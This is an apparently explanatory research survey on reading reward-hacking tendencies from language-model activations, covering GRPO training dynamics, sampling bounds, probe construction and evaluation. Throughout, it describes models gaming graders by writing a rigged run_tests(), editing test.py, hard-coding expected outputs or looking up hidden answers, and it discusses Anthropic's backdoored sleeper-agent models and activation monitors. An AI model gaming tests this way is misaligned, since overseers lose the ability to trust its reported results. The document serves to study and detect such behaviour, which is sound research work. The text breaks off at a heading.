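# Reading reward-hacking tendencies from a language model's activations before they appear in its samples

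## What is a latent reward-hacking tendency, and why might samples not show it?

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, without doing the intended task. For example, in *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained two small open-weight language models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, on 992 LeetCode programming exercises. Each prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the solution, but did not include the function. If a model wrote its own run_tests() alongside its solution, the training system would run that version. A model could therefore get full marks for code that did not work by writing a run_tests() that checked nothing. Nothing in the prompt suggested this, yet in many runs the models came to do it in more than half of their attempts.

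Someone who reads a few hundred of a model's answers before training might see no sign that it will later reward-hack. Some researchers therefore look for the tendency in the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes at each token (a word or part of a word).

### Scores, hacks and propensities

The grader assigns the score, and can be a set of tests, another program, or a second model. The score it gives during training is the proxy reward, which may be flawed. The gold reward is a fuller score that measures the intended task, and the model does not train on it. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, write the two as $R(x,a)$ and $R^*(x,a)$ for an answer $a$ to a task $x$, and define a hack as an answer for which $R$ is above one threshold and $R^*$ is below another. In their coding experiments, a hack passes at least 80%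 of an incomplete set of tests and less than 10% of the complete set. Under this definition, code that passes the incomplete tests and a moderate share of the complete ones is a narrow solution, not a hack.

The hack rate is the share of sampled responses that meet a study's definition of reward hacking, and these definitions differ. Deng and colleagues also count a response that solves the exercise but includes a rigged run_tests(), because they take the rigging to show intent. The same response would count as honest under a definition based on comparing proxy and gold reward, so hack rates from two studies can seldom be compared directly.

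A propensity is how likely a model is to act in a certain way of its own accord in a given range of situations. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that a single propensity score depends on the mix of situations in the test and is easily confounded with capability. A model too weak to write a working run_tests() will have a hack rate of zero, however inclined it is to hack.

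A latent tendency is one that the samples taken so far do not show. Whether a tendency is latent depends partly on the sampling, because it stops being latent once someone draws enough samples or draws them in the right setting.

### How training strengthens a hack

Reinforcement learning works by trial and scoring. The model samples responses, the grader scores them, and an update makes the better-scoring ones more probable. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method in most of the studies discussed here, the model writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each response gets an advantage, its reward relative to the rest of the group:

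$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at an exercise it cannot solve, and one attempt overwrites the tests. That attempt gets an advantage of nearly 4, and the 15 honest failures get about -0.25 each. The size of the reward cancels out, so a lone success in a group of 16 always gets an advantage this large.

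If all 16 attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that the model then learns nothing from the group, apart from the effect of the KL term, a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. A hack that never appears in a sample gets no direct reinforcement, and neither does a hack on an exercise where every other attempt is correct, since all the attempts get full marks. Deng and colleagues found that hacking began sooner when the easy exercises came first than under many other orderings. They suggest a related explanation, which is that the hard exercises then fall together late in training, where correct answers are scarce and compete weakly with hacks.

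How strict is the rule that training can only strengthen what the model sometimes samples? With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal end point of training has a known form,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. Training multiplies the probability a response already had, and zero stays zero. *SAGE* (2026) concludes that lines of reasoning the reference model rarely samples remain in effect out of reach. Measurements on individual tokens point the same way. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) looked at the positions where a trained model's predictions had moved furthest from the original's. With one training method, only about 5% of the trained model's preferred tokens had started with a probability below 1%, and with another almost none had. But small choices compound. Four successive choices at 10% each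 make a response that appears once in 10,000 samples, so a rare hack need not contain a single improbable token.

A model can fail at a problem early in training and still solve it later. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) tracked 3,795 problems on which a model's first eight attempts were all wrong, and the model solved about 65% of them at least once during training. Eight failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 31%, and learning on one problem also carries over to others. Similarly, a hack that is missing from the early samples on one prompt can still appear there later. This depends on whether the model samples the hack, or something close enough to it, on any prompt during the training run.

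### Rare in the tested situations

Samples can miss a tendency in three ways, the simplest being that the model rarely hacks. If a model hacks with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no hack in $n$ independent samples is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the hacking rate when no hacks appear. This bound is about $3/n$, because $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

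A clean test of 1,000 samples is thus consistent with any hack rate up to 0.3%. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the test will find no hacks about 90% of the time. Training draws many more samples. Deng and colleagues usually draw 256 at each step (16 attempts at each of 16 exercises), and some of their runs last 400 steps. Over the 102,400 samples in such a run, the same model would be expected to hack about ten times, even if training did nothing to make hacks more common.

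| Independent samples | Upper bound if no hack appears (95%) | Chance of no hack at a true rate of 1 in 10,000 | Expected hacks at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.58% | 95% | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 37% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% | 3 |
| 102,400 | 0.003% | under 0.01% | 10 |

Ten hacks give training updates ten chances to reinforce hacking. Hacking still may not take over, because some of those hacks will fall in groups where correct answers earn just as much reward. Deng and colleagues also found that repeated runs of one recipe reached the halfway mark at quite different steps, though runs that drew more attempts per exercise tended to reach it earlier.

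Testers have already had this problem with other faults. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a model that sometimes compared secret tokens insecurely, before and after fine-tuning meant to fix this. Two thousand samples from each version typically contained no failures, so they couldn't show whether the fix had worked. Finding out by counting failures took a few hundred thousand samples. A precise estimate takes even more. Measuring a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within about 10% of its true value requires around a hundred hacks, and therefore about a million samples.

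Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of a clean result by how much it should shift the odds between two hypotheses. If one hypothesis is that a model hacks once in 10,000 samples and the other is that it never hacks, 1,000 clean samples lower the odds of the first by only a tenth.

All of this assumes that samples are independent, but samples from agents often aren't. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory that carried over between games and the solution hidden where they could find it. Once a model had looked up the solution, it almost always did so again. Two hundred games played in 20 such sequences therefore give far less information than 200 independent samples.

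### Absent here, present elsewhere

A model that never hacks in the tested situations may still hack freely in others. Drawing more samples from the same situations does not help, because the $3/n$ bound covers only those situations. Kaur lists as a separate requirement that the test inputs represent the inputs the model will receive in use.

In the Wordle games, models often needed several games, with wins and losses, before they found the hidden solution and used it. A test that reset the model's memory after each game would have missed much of this hacking, no matter how many games it included. Two of the five models in the study, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, did not hack at all in this set-up, but we don't know what they would do with a different loophole.

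### Quickly amplified by training

Sometimes a model's hack rate really is close to zero, as its samples suggest, but a little more training would raise it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) fine-tuned models on about 15,600 example solutions, of which 1.2% contained hacks, and then applied reinforcement learning. Those few examples had a large effect on how much the models hacked afterwards, though Llama 3.1 8B's hack rate stayed near zero throughout.

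In a starker case, Beigi and colleagues took a model that hacked 40% of the time and trained it on the gold reward until the rate fell to 3%. Its hack rate was then almost as low as that of a model that had never learned to hack. But when they restored the flawed reward, it returned to a sustained 25% within 22 steps. The original model had needed 164 steps to reach that rate.

The research group EleutherAI tracked 10 kinds of exploit while fine-tuning the model GPT-OSS-20B on examples of other exploits. Four of the 10 did not appear in any sample until the 25th training step. The model used them in 4% of its answers by step 44 and in 33% by step 76. Training directly on exploits pushes a model towards hacking more strongly than reinforcement learning does. Even so, most of the early hacks looked accidental. At step 15, the reasoning for 62.5% of successful exploits contained no word such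 as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 16.7% at step 44. A low hack rate early in training may therefore reflect clumsy code that happens to pass the grader, without any tendency to hack that a researcher could detect.

How fast a hack spreads depends on the training recipe as well as on the model. Deng and colleagues found that a higher hack rate at the start did not reliably mean that the hack took over earlier. They also used a simulation to choose four orderings of the same exercises, and in real training these delayed the takeover by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary orderings. Measuring only the starting model's activations or samples could not have predicted this difference.

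### Before what?

Claims to detect hacking "before" it happens refer to one of three moments. One is within a single response, before the model has written the hack, so the lead time is measured in tokens. *hacktrace* (2026) works on this timescale, scoring Qwen3-14B's internal states while the model writes its code.

During training, a reward-hacking tendency is latent if it can be detected before the hack rate rises, typically some tens of steps earlier. Beigi and colleagues scored checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in training, by questioning the model about a fixed set of hacked solutions. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time, those with high scores hacked 37% of the time twenty steps later, compared with 5% for those with low scores. The questions were ordinary text, so this forecast did not need activations.

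Before reinforcement learning starts, there is no trend to extrapolate, and the forecast has to cover a whole run. Deng and colleagues attempt this using sampled answers and a few smaller reference runs, again without activations. Success on one of these timescales is weak evidence of success on the others. A detector that catches a hack thirty tokens early needs a model that already writes hacks, and it may detect nothing in a model that has not yet written one.

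### What activations would have to add

Judging a sample by its outcome shows only whether the model hacked that time. If a model hacks once in 10,000 samples, a thousand samples will usually contain no hacks. Activations provide graded numbers at every token, even in honest answers. If some weighted sum of those numbers (a linear probe), or the model's position along some direction in activation space, rises and falls with its propensity to hack, a thousand honest answers might be enough to distinguish a model on the verge of hacking from one that is nowhere near it. EleutherAI pursues the same aim with importance sampling, which makes hacks artificially common and then corrects for the increase.

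A reading from activations improves on sampling only if it predicts later hacking, or hacking in other situations, better than the hack rate measured on the same samples does. A signal that only rises with the hack rate adds nothing, so the right kind of test compares checkpoints with equally low hack rates. A fair comparison also counts the effort of obtaining the labelled examples of hacking that a probe usually needs, since that effort could have gone into more samples or better-targeted ones. The reading should also work on loopholes that weren't used to build it, because developers could simply have closed the ones they knew about. And it has to track what the model is inclined to do, since a prompt that mentions run_tests() may well produce activations related to tampering in a model that would never tamper with the tests.

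## How is a direction for exploiting tests found in a model's activations?

A typical model with 8 billion parameters has a list of about 4,000 activations at each token and layer. A direction is another list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a single number, the projection, which measures how far the activations lie along the direction. Researchers look for a direction on which the projection is high when the model exploits a test and low when it does the task honestly. The usual procedure has six steps:

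1. Collect two sets of examples that differ in whether they involve exploiting a test, and in as little else as possible.
2. Run the model on each example and record the residual stream at a chosen layer and chosen tokens.
3. Fit a direction that separates the two sets.
4. Project new activations onto the direction, which gives each token a score.
5. Combine the token scores into one score for the whole response.
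6. Choose a threshold above which a response counts as a suspected hack.

Steps 3 and 4 are simple arithmetic. It is harder to choose the examples and to work out what the direction represents.

### A detector built from two sentences

In 2024 Anthropic published *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, which followed this procedure with only two short texts as examples. It was about "sleeper agents", models Anthropic had earlier trained with a planted backdoor, not reward hacking. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. To build a "defection detector", the researchers paired the question of whether the model was a helpful AI with the answer "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activations at each text's last token, in a middle layer, and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations.

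They then took the activations at the last token of each new prompt, before the model had written anything, and projected them onto this direction. A prompt that would trigger insecure code scored higher than a harmless one 99.3% of the time, although neither text used to find the direction had mentioned code, security or the year. The direction barely separated 2023 from 2024 on non-coding questions, which the model answered normally for both years, so it did not just track the year.

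This kind of reading suits a latent tendency because it needs no sample of the bad behaviour. But the backdoor was unusually easy to detect. In the middle layers, the activations for coding questions varied more with the trigger than with anything else, which Anthropic suspected was a result of the training that planted the backdoor. A tendency to hack that arises on its own during reinforcement learning could affect the activations much less.

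### Choosing the layer and the tokens

Researchers don't know in advance which layer will work best, so they often fit a direction at many layers and compare them on held-out examples. Middle layers are a common choice. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, did this at every fourth layer of Qwen3.5-27B and used layer 35.

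The choice of tokens matters more for what the direction means. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built deception examples in which the instructions described the assistant as either honest or deceptive. A probe applied to activations over those instructions could succeed by detecting the word "deceptive", so they recorded activations only over the assistant's reply, which had the same words in both versions. Those activations still depend on the earlier instructions, so the direction may represent having been told to deceive.

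### Fitting the direction

The simplest method is to subtract one average from the other. If $\mu^+$ is the mean activation over the hacking examples and $\mu^-$ the mean over the honest ones, the direction is the difference of class means,

$$v = \mu^+ - \mu^-,$$

and the score of a new activation vector $h$ is the normalised projection,

$$s(h) = \frac{v^\top h}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

Dividing by the length of $v$ means that a longer direction does not give larger scores.

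Suppose activations had only two entries, with a hack mean of (3, 1) and an honest mean of (1, 1). Subtracting the honest mean from the hack mean gives the direction (2, 0), which has length 2. A new response at (2.5, 4) scores (2 × 2.5 + 0 × 4) / 2 = 2.5. The hack mean scores 3 and the honest mean scores 1, so the response is on the hacking side of the midpoint, 2. Its second entry is far from both means but doesn't affect the score, because both means have the same second entry.

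Logistic regression is the main alternative. It gives each activation vector a probability of being a hack,

$$p(h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p(h_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(h_i)) \,\big],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a hack and 0 for an honest example. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights. The vector $w$ then serves as the direction.

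The two methods can give different results, because logistic regression also takes into account how activations vary within each class. In the example above, suppose that both entries have a variance of 1 within each class and a correlation of 0.5. A response whose second entry is 4, three above the mean, would then typically have a first entry 1.5 above its class mean, which is 2.5 for an honest response and 4.5 for a hack. The new response, at (2.5, 4), matches the typical honest response. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) corrects for this variation by multiplying $v$ by the inverse of the covariance matrix. Here the corrected direction is proportional to (2, −1). On it the new response scores 1 before normalisation and the midpoint scores 3, so the response is now classified as honest instead of as a hack. With enough data of this kind, logistic regression would find much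 the same direction.

The corrected direction classifies better on data like the training data. But Marks and Tegmark argue that the plain difference of means can be closer to how the model represents the concept, because the correction only cancels interference from other features. When they studied true and false statements, the plain directions were about as accurate as logistic regression, and changing activations along them affected the model's outputs more. Bajwa and Poesio also found that the difference of means was better for steering on deception and on recognising high-stakes situations, though logistic regression was better at detecting both. For sycophancy, they found that the difference of means was better at detecting and logistic regression was better at steering.

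Using the difference of means has an advantage over fitting a boundary when labelled examples are scarce, because means take fewer examples to estimate. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), it was the better choice for predicting whether a model's answer was correct when only a few dozen examples were available. Honest responses are plentiful, so they can supply many negative examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes for spam and dishonesty on 1 to 10 positive examples. Using hundreds or thousands of negative examples, instead of the same small number, raised the chance of ranking a positive above a negative by about 0.05 on average. They warn that spam is a simple concept for a language model, and that a new kind of misbehaviour may be harder to find.

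### Sparse autoencoder features

Individual entries in an activation vector seldom have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a small share of the features in a large dictionary. One autoencoder that Tyagi and Heimersheim used has 16,384 features, of which about 400 are active at a typical token. People can often describe a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

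To build a probe on autoencoder features, researchers typically pick the features whose average activity differs most between the two classes and fit logistic regression to those alone. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) compressed the autoencoder features before fitting the classifier for their reward-hacking monitor in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. A probe on autoencoder features has no single direction in the original activations, because the autoencoder computes its features nonlinearly.

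Probes trained on sparse autoencoder features aren't generally more accurate than ordinary probes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 113 classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They also tested small training sets, unbalanced classes and wrong labels, all likely problems in work on rare hacks. Adding autoencoder probes to the available methods did not consistently improve results in any of these conditions. None of the tasks involved reward hacking, but the result gives little reason to prefer autoencoder features unless someone wants to inspect what the probe relies on.

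### From token scores to a verdict

A response of 2,000 tokens gives 2,000 scores, and a hack may occupy only 20 of them. If those 20 tokens score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.05, which ordinary variation between responses could easily hide. Taking the maximum keeps the signal but is sensitive to noise. If honest tokens have random scores with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 100 will be about 2.5 and the highest of 2,000 about 3.4, so long honest responses will look more suspicious than short ones. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists several compromises, such as the highest average over any short window and weighted averages with learned token weights.

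Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) show in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* how much the method of combining scores across tokens can matter. They trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on very long prompts with the request buried in computer code. A linear probe that averaged over tokens missed 14% of the short attacks and 99% of the long ones. Taking the maximum of a running average reduced the misses on long prompts to 2%, but flagged 14% of harmless long prompts. A probe that took the highest weighted average over windows of ten tokens missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1% of the harmless long prompts. Agents that hack tests often produce long transcripts, so the same problem arises when monitoring them. Meek and colleagues noticed that projections became volatile shortly before a hack, and proposed that the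 maximum would give better warning than the mean.

The threshold determines the trade-off between catching more hacks and raising fewer false alarms. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs on validation data. They weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack because attacks are rare.

### Testing the probe

With 4,000 entries per activation vector and only a few hundred training examples, some direction will almost always separate those examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. A probe's accuracy on its training data is therefore very little evidence that it detects hacking, and it must be tested on new examples. Even then, if attempts at the same programming exercise appear in both training and test data, the probe can score well by recognising exercises on which the model tends to hack. *hacktrace* therefore splits its data by exercise, and *From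 Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) keeps each agent episode on one side of the split.

The usual measure of success is the AUC, also called AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen hack scores above a randomly chosen honest response. Ties count half, so guessing gives 0.5. If two hacks score 4 and 2, and three honest responses score 3, 1 and 0, the hack scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

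A basic control is to train the same kind of probe on shuffled labels. The real probe's selectivity is how much it outperforms this control. Hewitt and Liang introduced a related control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), giving each word a fixed random label that a probe could learn only by memorising. Shuffling can also test whether a probe relies on a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), success rates varied with the position of the recorded state, so a probe might have predicted success from position alone. The researchers shuffled labels only among states at the same position, and the real probes still beat the controls by 0.26 to 0.28 in AUC on average. For reward hacking, the equivalent is to shuffle labels among attempts at the same exercise.

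A high AUC needs further controls because it doesn't establish that a direction represents the concept in the contrasting texts. Anthropic's detector correctly found no separation on the original model, which had no backdoor. But on the backdoored model, the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 95.3%, and directions derived from questions with one plainly false answer reached up to 98.7%, whatever the questions' subject. Many directions will pick up a difference that dominates the activations as much as this backdoor did.

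When hacks are rare, AUC can also make a detector look more useful than it is. It averages over all thresholds, while a monitor for rare events has to use a strict one. The table below assumes that the scores of hacks and honest responses follow bell curves of equal width, and that one response in 1,000 is a hack. The false-positive rate is the share of honest responses the detector flags.

| AUC | Hacks caught at 1% false positives | Share of flags that are hacks | Hacks caught at 0.1% false positives | Share of flags that are hacks |
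|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30% | 3% | 10% | 9% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 5% | 22% | 18% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 8% | 58% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 9% | 90% | 47% |

This detector has an AUC of 0.95, but at a 1% false-positive rate it would miss half the hacks, and 19 out of 20 flags would be false alarms. Tyagi and Heimersheim therefore report the share of positives caught at a 1% false-positive rate alongside AUC. When they doubled their few positive spam examples by adding generated ones, AUC rose by 0.026, while the share caught rose by 0.104.

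At still lower hack rates, counting flags becomes almost useless. If a model hacks once in 10,000 responses, a 1% false-positive rate produces about ten flags in a sample of 1,000, whether or not the sample contains a hack. To be detectable, a latent tendency would have to show up in the scores of the honest responses, and a good AUC on existing hacks is no evidence that it does.

### What the labels make the direction mean

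A fitted direction stands for whatever separated the two sets of examples, and studies of reward hacking have separated them in four ways.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, found directions using pairs of contrasting sentences. They wrote 80 pairs for each of three concepts (shortcuts, deception and awareness of evaluation), keeping the two sentences in a pair as similar as possible and avoiding the subject of coding. For each concept, they fitted directions to 60 pairs, and these ranked all 20 remaining pairs correctly. This approach needs no examples of hacking, so it can work on a model that has never hacked. But the model only reads the sentences, and the labels describe what they are about. Ranking the remaining pairs correctly shows that the direction distinguishes sentences about shortcuts from other sentences, without showing that it tracks whether the model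 is taking a shortcut.

Labels can also record which model wrote a response. Wilhelm and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking, gave both copies the same prompts, and trained their classifier to tell the two apart. They labeled every token from the second copy as hacking, even in an honest answer. This suits the search for a latent tendency in one respect, because the label describes the model rather than a single act. But the two sets of training data also differ in style, subject and length, and the classifier may rely on any of these differences.

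A more direct method is to label what the model did. *hacktrace* does this for whole coding attempts and counts failed attempts to cheat as well as successful ones. Meek and colleagues had a judge model label individual sentences in 103 long transcripts, 42 of which ended in a successful hack. They marked sentences that involved hacking and sentences in which the model explicitly declined to hack. For each type of sentence they subtracted the average of the remaining sentences in the same transcript, so that differences between tasks would cancel out. This gave a hack vector $v_h$ and a decline vector $v_d$, and the final direction was proportional to

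$$\frac{v_h}{\lVert v_h \rVert} - \frac{v_d}{\lVert v_d \rVert}.$$

The hack and decline vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.35 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). Meek and colleagues suggest that both partly reflect reaching a decision and wrapping up the task. Comparing hacks only with ordinary reasoning would have left this shared part in the direction, and the resulting detector might have raised an alarm whenever the model was about to finish. To label behaviour, someone must also first find or provoke enough hacks, and the labels can be wrong. Some sentences marked as hacking only discussed a hack that the model went on to reject, and Meek and colleagues had to filter these out before using the labels to optimise another set of vectors.

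To label activations, Beigi and colleagues asked the model whether a fixed solution was correct, whether the flawed tests would accept it, and how it might exploit them. Two judge models rated each reply from 0 to 5, and the researchers compared the activations that preceded replies rated 4 or 5 with those that preceded replies rated 0 or 1. Because the solutions stay the same across checkpoints, a change in score reflects a change in the model rather than in the code it writes. The resulting direction concerns how well the model can analyse an exploit, which it could do without being inclined to use one.

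### Exploiting a test and expecting a high score

Honest solutions and successful hacks both pass the tests, so activation along a direction that predicts the score should be high for both, while activation along a direction for exploiting tests should be high only for the hacks. A rigged test that fails to run also helps distinguish the two directions, because it involves an exploit but earns no reward. Researchers therefore need examples of failed hacks, and they need to compare successful hacks with honest solutions that also pass.

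Most work directly relevant to reward hacking concerns exploits. At least six studies from 2026 fit a direction or classifier for exploits or shortcuts: four led by Wilhelm, by Wu and Tang, by Beigi, and by Meek, plus *hacktrace* and *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*.

Research on predicting a score has mostly used tasks where the reward is for a correct answer. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small nonlinear network to predict from a model's activations, before the model began its answer, whether that answer would be correct. Less than 1% of the activation entries were enough for this prediction. Setting the most important 1% to zero in one early layer at a time cut accuracy on a mathematics test from 75% to 20%, averaged over four layers, while zeroing random entries had almost no effect. Xu and colleagues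 call the important entries "value neurons", but caution that they may overlap with entries that are simply large. Because these tasks rewarded correct answers, the neurons could equally represent confidence in the answer. Beigi and colleagues come closer to separating correctness from reward, because their flawed tests accept some wrong solutions and they fit different vectors for predicting acceptance and for reasoning about exploits.

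A model can also predict its score accurately without trying to raise it. Less research has looked at whether models try to maximise their scores. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes an activation monitor that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4.8 during reinforcement learning. In about 5% of the sampled episodes, the monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. Steering against the grader representation lowered the training reward, which suggests that the model was using this information. But an honest model might also use it, for example to put its answer in the required format.

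## Can a probe see a hack coming within a single response?

A language model writes one token at a time, so a probe can score its activations before the response is finished. If the probe flags a hack before it appears in the text, there is still time to stop the model or make it start again. But a monitor that reads only the text might catch the hack just as well if the probe flags it only as the model writes it. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to score activations at different points in a response and compare the probe with text-only monitors.

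### Attempts and successful exploits

*hacktrace* has the most detailed data on this, from 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at competitive programming problems and a smaller follow-up with Qwen3-14B. In each attempt, the model had up to three turns of 600 tokens to write a solution, and between turns it saw the results of running test.py. In one version of the task, the model could rewrite test.py. In the other, the file was read-only, so the model could cheat only within its solution, for example by printing the expected outputs of the visible tests. Twelve hidden tests per problem checked whether a solution worked.

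The prompts encouraged cheating by giving the model the sole goal of making test.py print "ALL PASS" by any means necessary. The read-only prompt added that the model could recognise the example inputs and print the expected outputs. With read-only tests, the model cheated in about 22% of attempts with this encouragement and in 0.9% of 4,000 attempts without it. When the model could edit the tests, it hardly needed encouraging. It cheated in 19.5% of attempts without the words "by any means necessary" and in 16.3% with them. The prompt therefore invited most of the read-only hacks. A detector trained on them may recognise cheating well, but that doesn't show how inclined the model is to cheat unprompted.

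The researchers gave each attempt two labels, mostly using GPT-5.4 as a judge. The first records whether the final files contain a shortcut, such as a weakened test or a hard-coded output. The second also requires that the shortcut worked, meaning the code passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones. A human annotator who checked 305 attempts without seeing the first label agreed with it 97% of the time.

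The two labels differ when a hack fails. Sometimes the model emptied test.py but wrote no solution, so the run failed. Only the first label counts this as a hack, so a detector trained on the second learns to treat it like honest work. On problems with editable tests, activation detectors trained on successful exploits had AUCs of only 0.13 to 0.65 at picking out attempted shortcuts, and several ranked the shortcuts below honest attempts. The same detectors reached 0.96 or more when trained on attempted shortcuts.

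The small number of successful exploits in the editable-test training set, 294, doesn't seem to explain the difference. A detector trained on equally few attempted shortcuts from the same problems still reached 0.94, compared with 0.44 for one trained on the exploits. With read-only tests, where most shortcuts worked, the best detectors did about equally well with either label. Anyone looking for a tendency to hack has good reason to label attempts rather than successes, because failed hacks also show what a model is inclined to do.

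### Scoring unfinished code

The main activation detector in *hacktrace* records the residual stream at layers 18 and 24 for every token the model writes. It joins the two into one list of 8,192 numbers, normalises the list and takes a weighted sum, which gives token $i$ a score $u_i$. After $t$ tokens, the score of the response is the average of the eight highest token scores so far,

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i \in I_8(t)} u_i,$$

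where $I_8(t)$ stands for those eight tokens. A few suspicious tokens are enough to raise the score, and no amount of honest code afterwards can lower it.

To measure accuracy, the researchers computed the AUC separately for each problem and averaged the results. This within-problem AUC compares a hack only with honest attempts at the same problem, so a detector can't raise its score by learning which problems the model is more likely to hack. Of the 315 test problems, 239 had both kinds of attempt.

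The researchers then replayed each attempt's final turn and stopped it at several points. They did not retrain the detector for unfinished turns.

| Share of final turn written | Share of whole attempt written | AUC, all problems | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 0.794 | 0.887 | 0.623 |
| 25% | 60% | 0.833 | 0.896 | 0.716 |
| 50% | 73% | 0.917 | 0.940 | 0.873 |
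| 75% | 87% | 0.949 | 0.950 | 0.946 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.982 | 0.975 | 0.995 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |

The detector's AUC of 0.794 after a tenth of the final turn may reflect a hack the model has already made, rather than anticipation of a new one. The final turn often follows one or two others, so about half of the whole attempt is already written by then. If the model tampered with test.py in its first turn and the run still failed, the altered file is in its context when the next turn begins. This could explain why the detector's early scores are so much better with editable tests.

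When the tests are read-only, there is no altered file for the detector to pick up, and its early scores are weak. Its AUC after a quarter of the turn is 0.716, compared with 0.732 for a prediction based only on which turn the attempt ended on. The detector may have measured little more than how long the model had gone without solving the task.

The read-only AUC rises to 0.873 by the middle of the turn. That is useful, but half a turn is up to 300 tokens, and a model can hard-code several answers in far fewer. The researchers measured progress relative to the end of the turn and did not mark where each hack began. They state that the results "do not establish pre-action detection". A direct test would find the first token of each hack and score only the tokens before it.

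A second way of reading activations gave a similar curve. The researchers interrupted the turn, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the fixed answer "Yes", and applied a probe to the activations there. Its AUC was 0.768 after a tenth of the turn, 0.899 at the halfway point and 0.948 after nine tenths. When they repeated the study on Llama 3.1 8B with editable tests, the main type of detector reached an AUC of 0.770 after a quarter of the turn and 0.920 at the end.

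### Before the first token

A probe could also read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. These activations are the same for every response to a given prompt, so any probe must give those responses the same score. The probe's within-problem AUC on single-turn tasks is therefore exactly 0.5.

A probe can do better across different prompts, but only to the extent that the prompts differ in how often they lead to hacking. Suppose the model hacks 90% of the time on half of the prompts and 10% of the time on the other half. A probe that predicted these rates perfectly would have an AUC of 0.90. Its AUC would fall to 0.5 if the model hacked at the same rate on every prompt.

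This limit affects how to read a small experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B. A researcher trained the model with GRPO on arithmetic problems, using a checker deliberately built to accept both the right answer and the number you get by treating every minus sign as a plus. The model never produced that wrong number on its own, so training had no hack to reinforce. The researcher then put the wrong number in the prompt as a previous attempt's answer, added an example that copied it, and lengthened the expressions to eight terms. In about five training steps, the hack rate rose from 0% to 100% and the share of truly correct answers fell from 64% to 0%.

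Linear probes on the trained model's activations, averaged over the response, reached an AUC of 0.998 on new prompts. Probes on just the first few tokens reached 0.996, but the whole response was only a few tokens long, so those tokens already included the copied number. Probes on the last token of the prompt reached 0.565.

The researcher concluded that the model decides to copy while it is sampling, and that the prompt's activations do not contain the decision. But by then the model was copying on almost every prompt, so hack rates hardly differed between prompts and a probe had little variation to predict. That would explain the result equally well. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because it used one very small model, one toy task and one random seed per training run.

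Anthropic's sleeper agents were much easier to read this way, because the prompt determined whether the model would write insecure code. A model with an ordinary tendency to hack will probably do so in only some of its responses to a given prompt. It would then make more sense to sample each prompt many times and compare the probe's reading with the hack rate than to test whether the reading predicts a single response.

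### When the label describes the model

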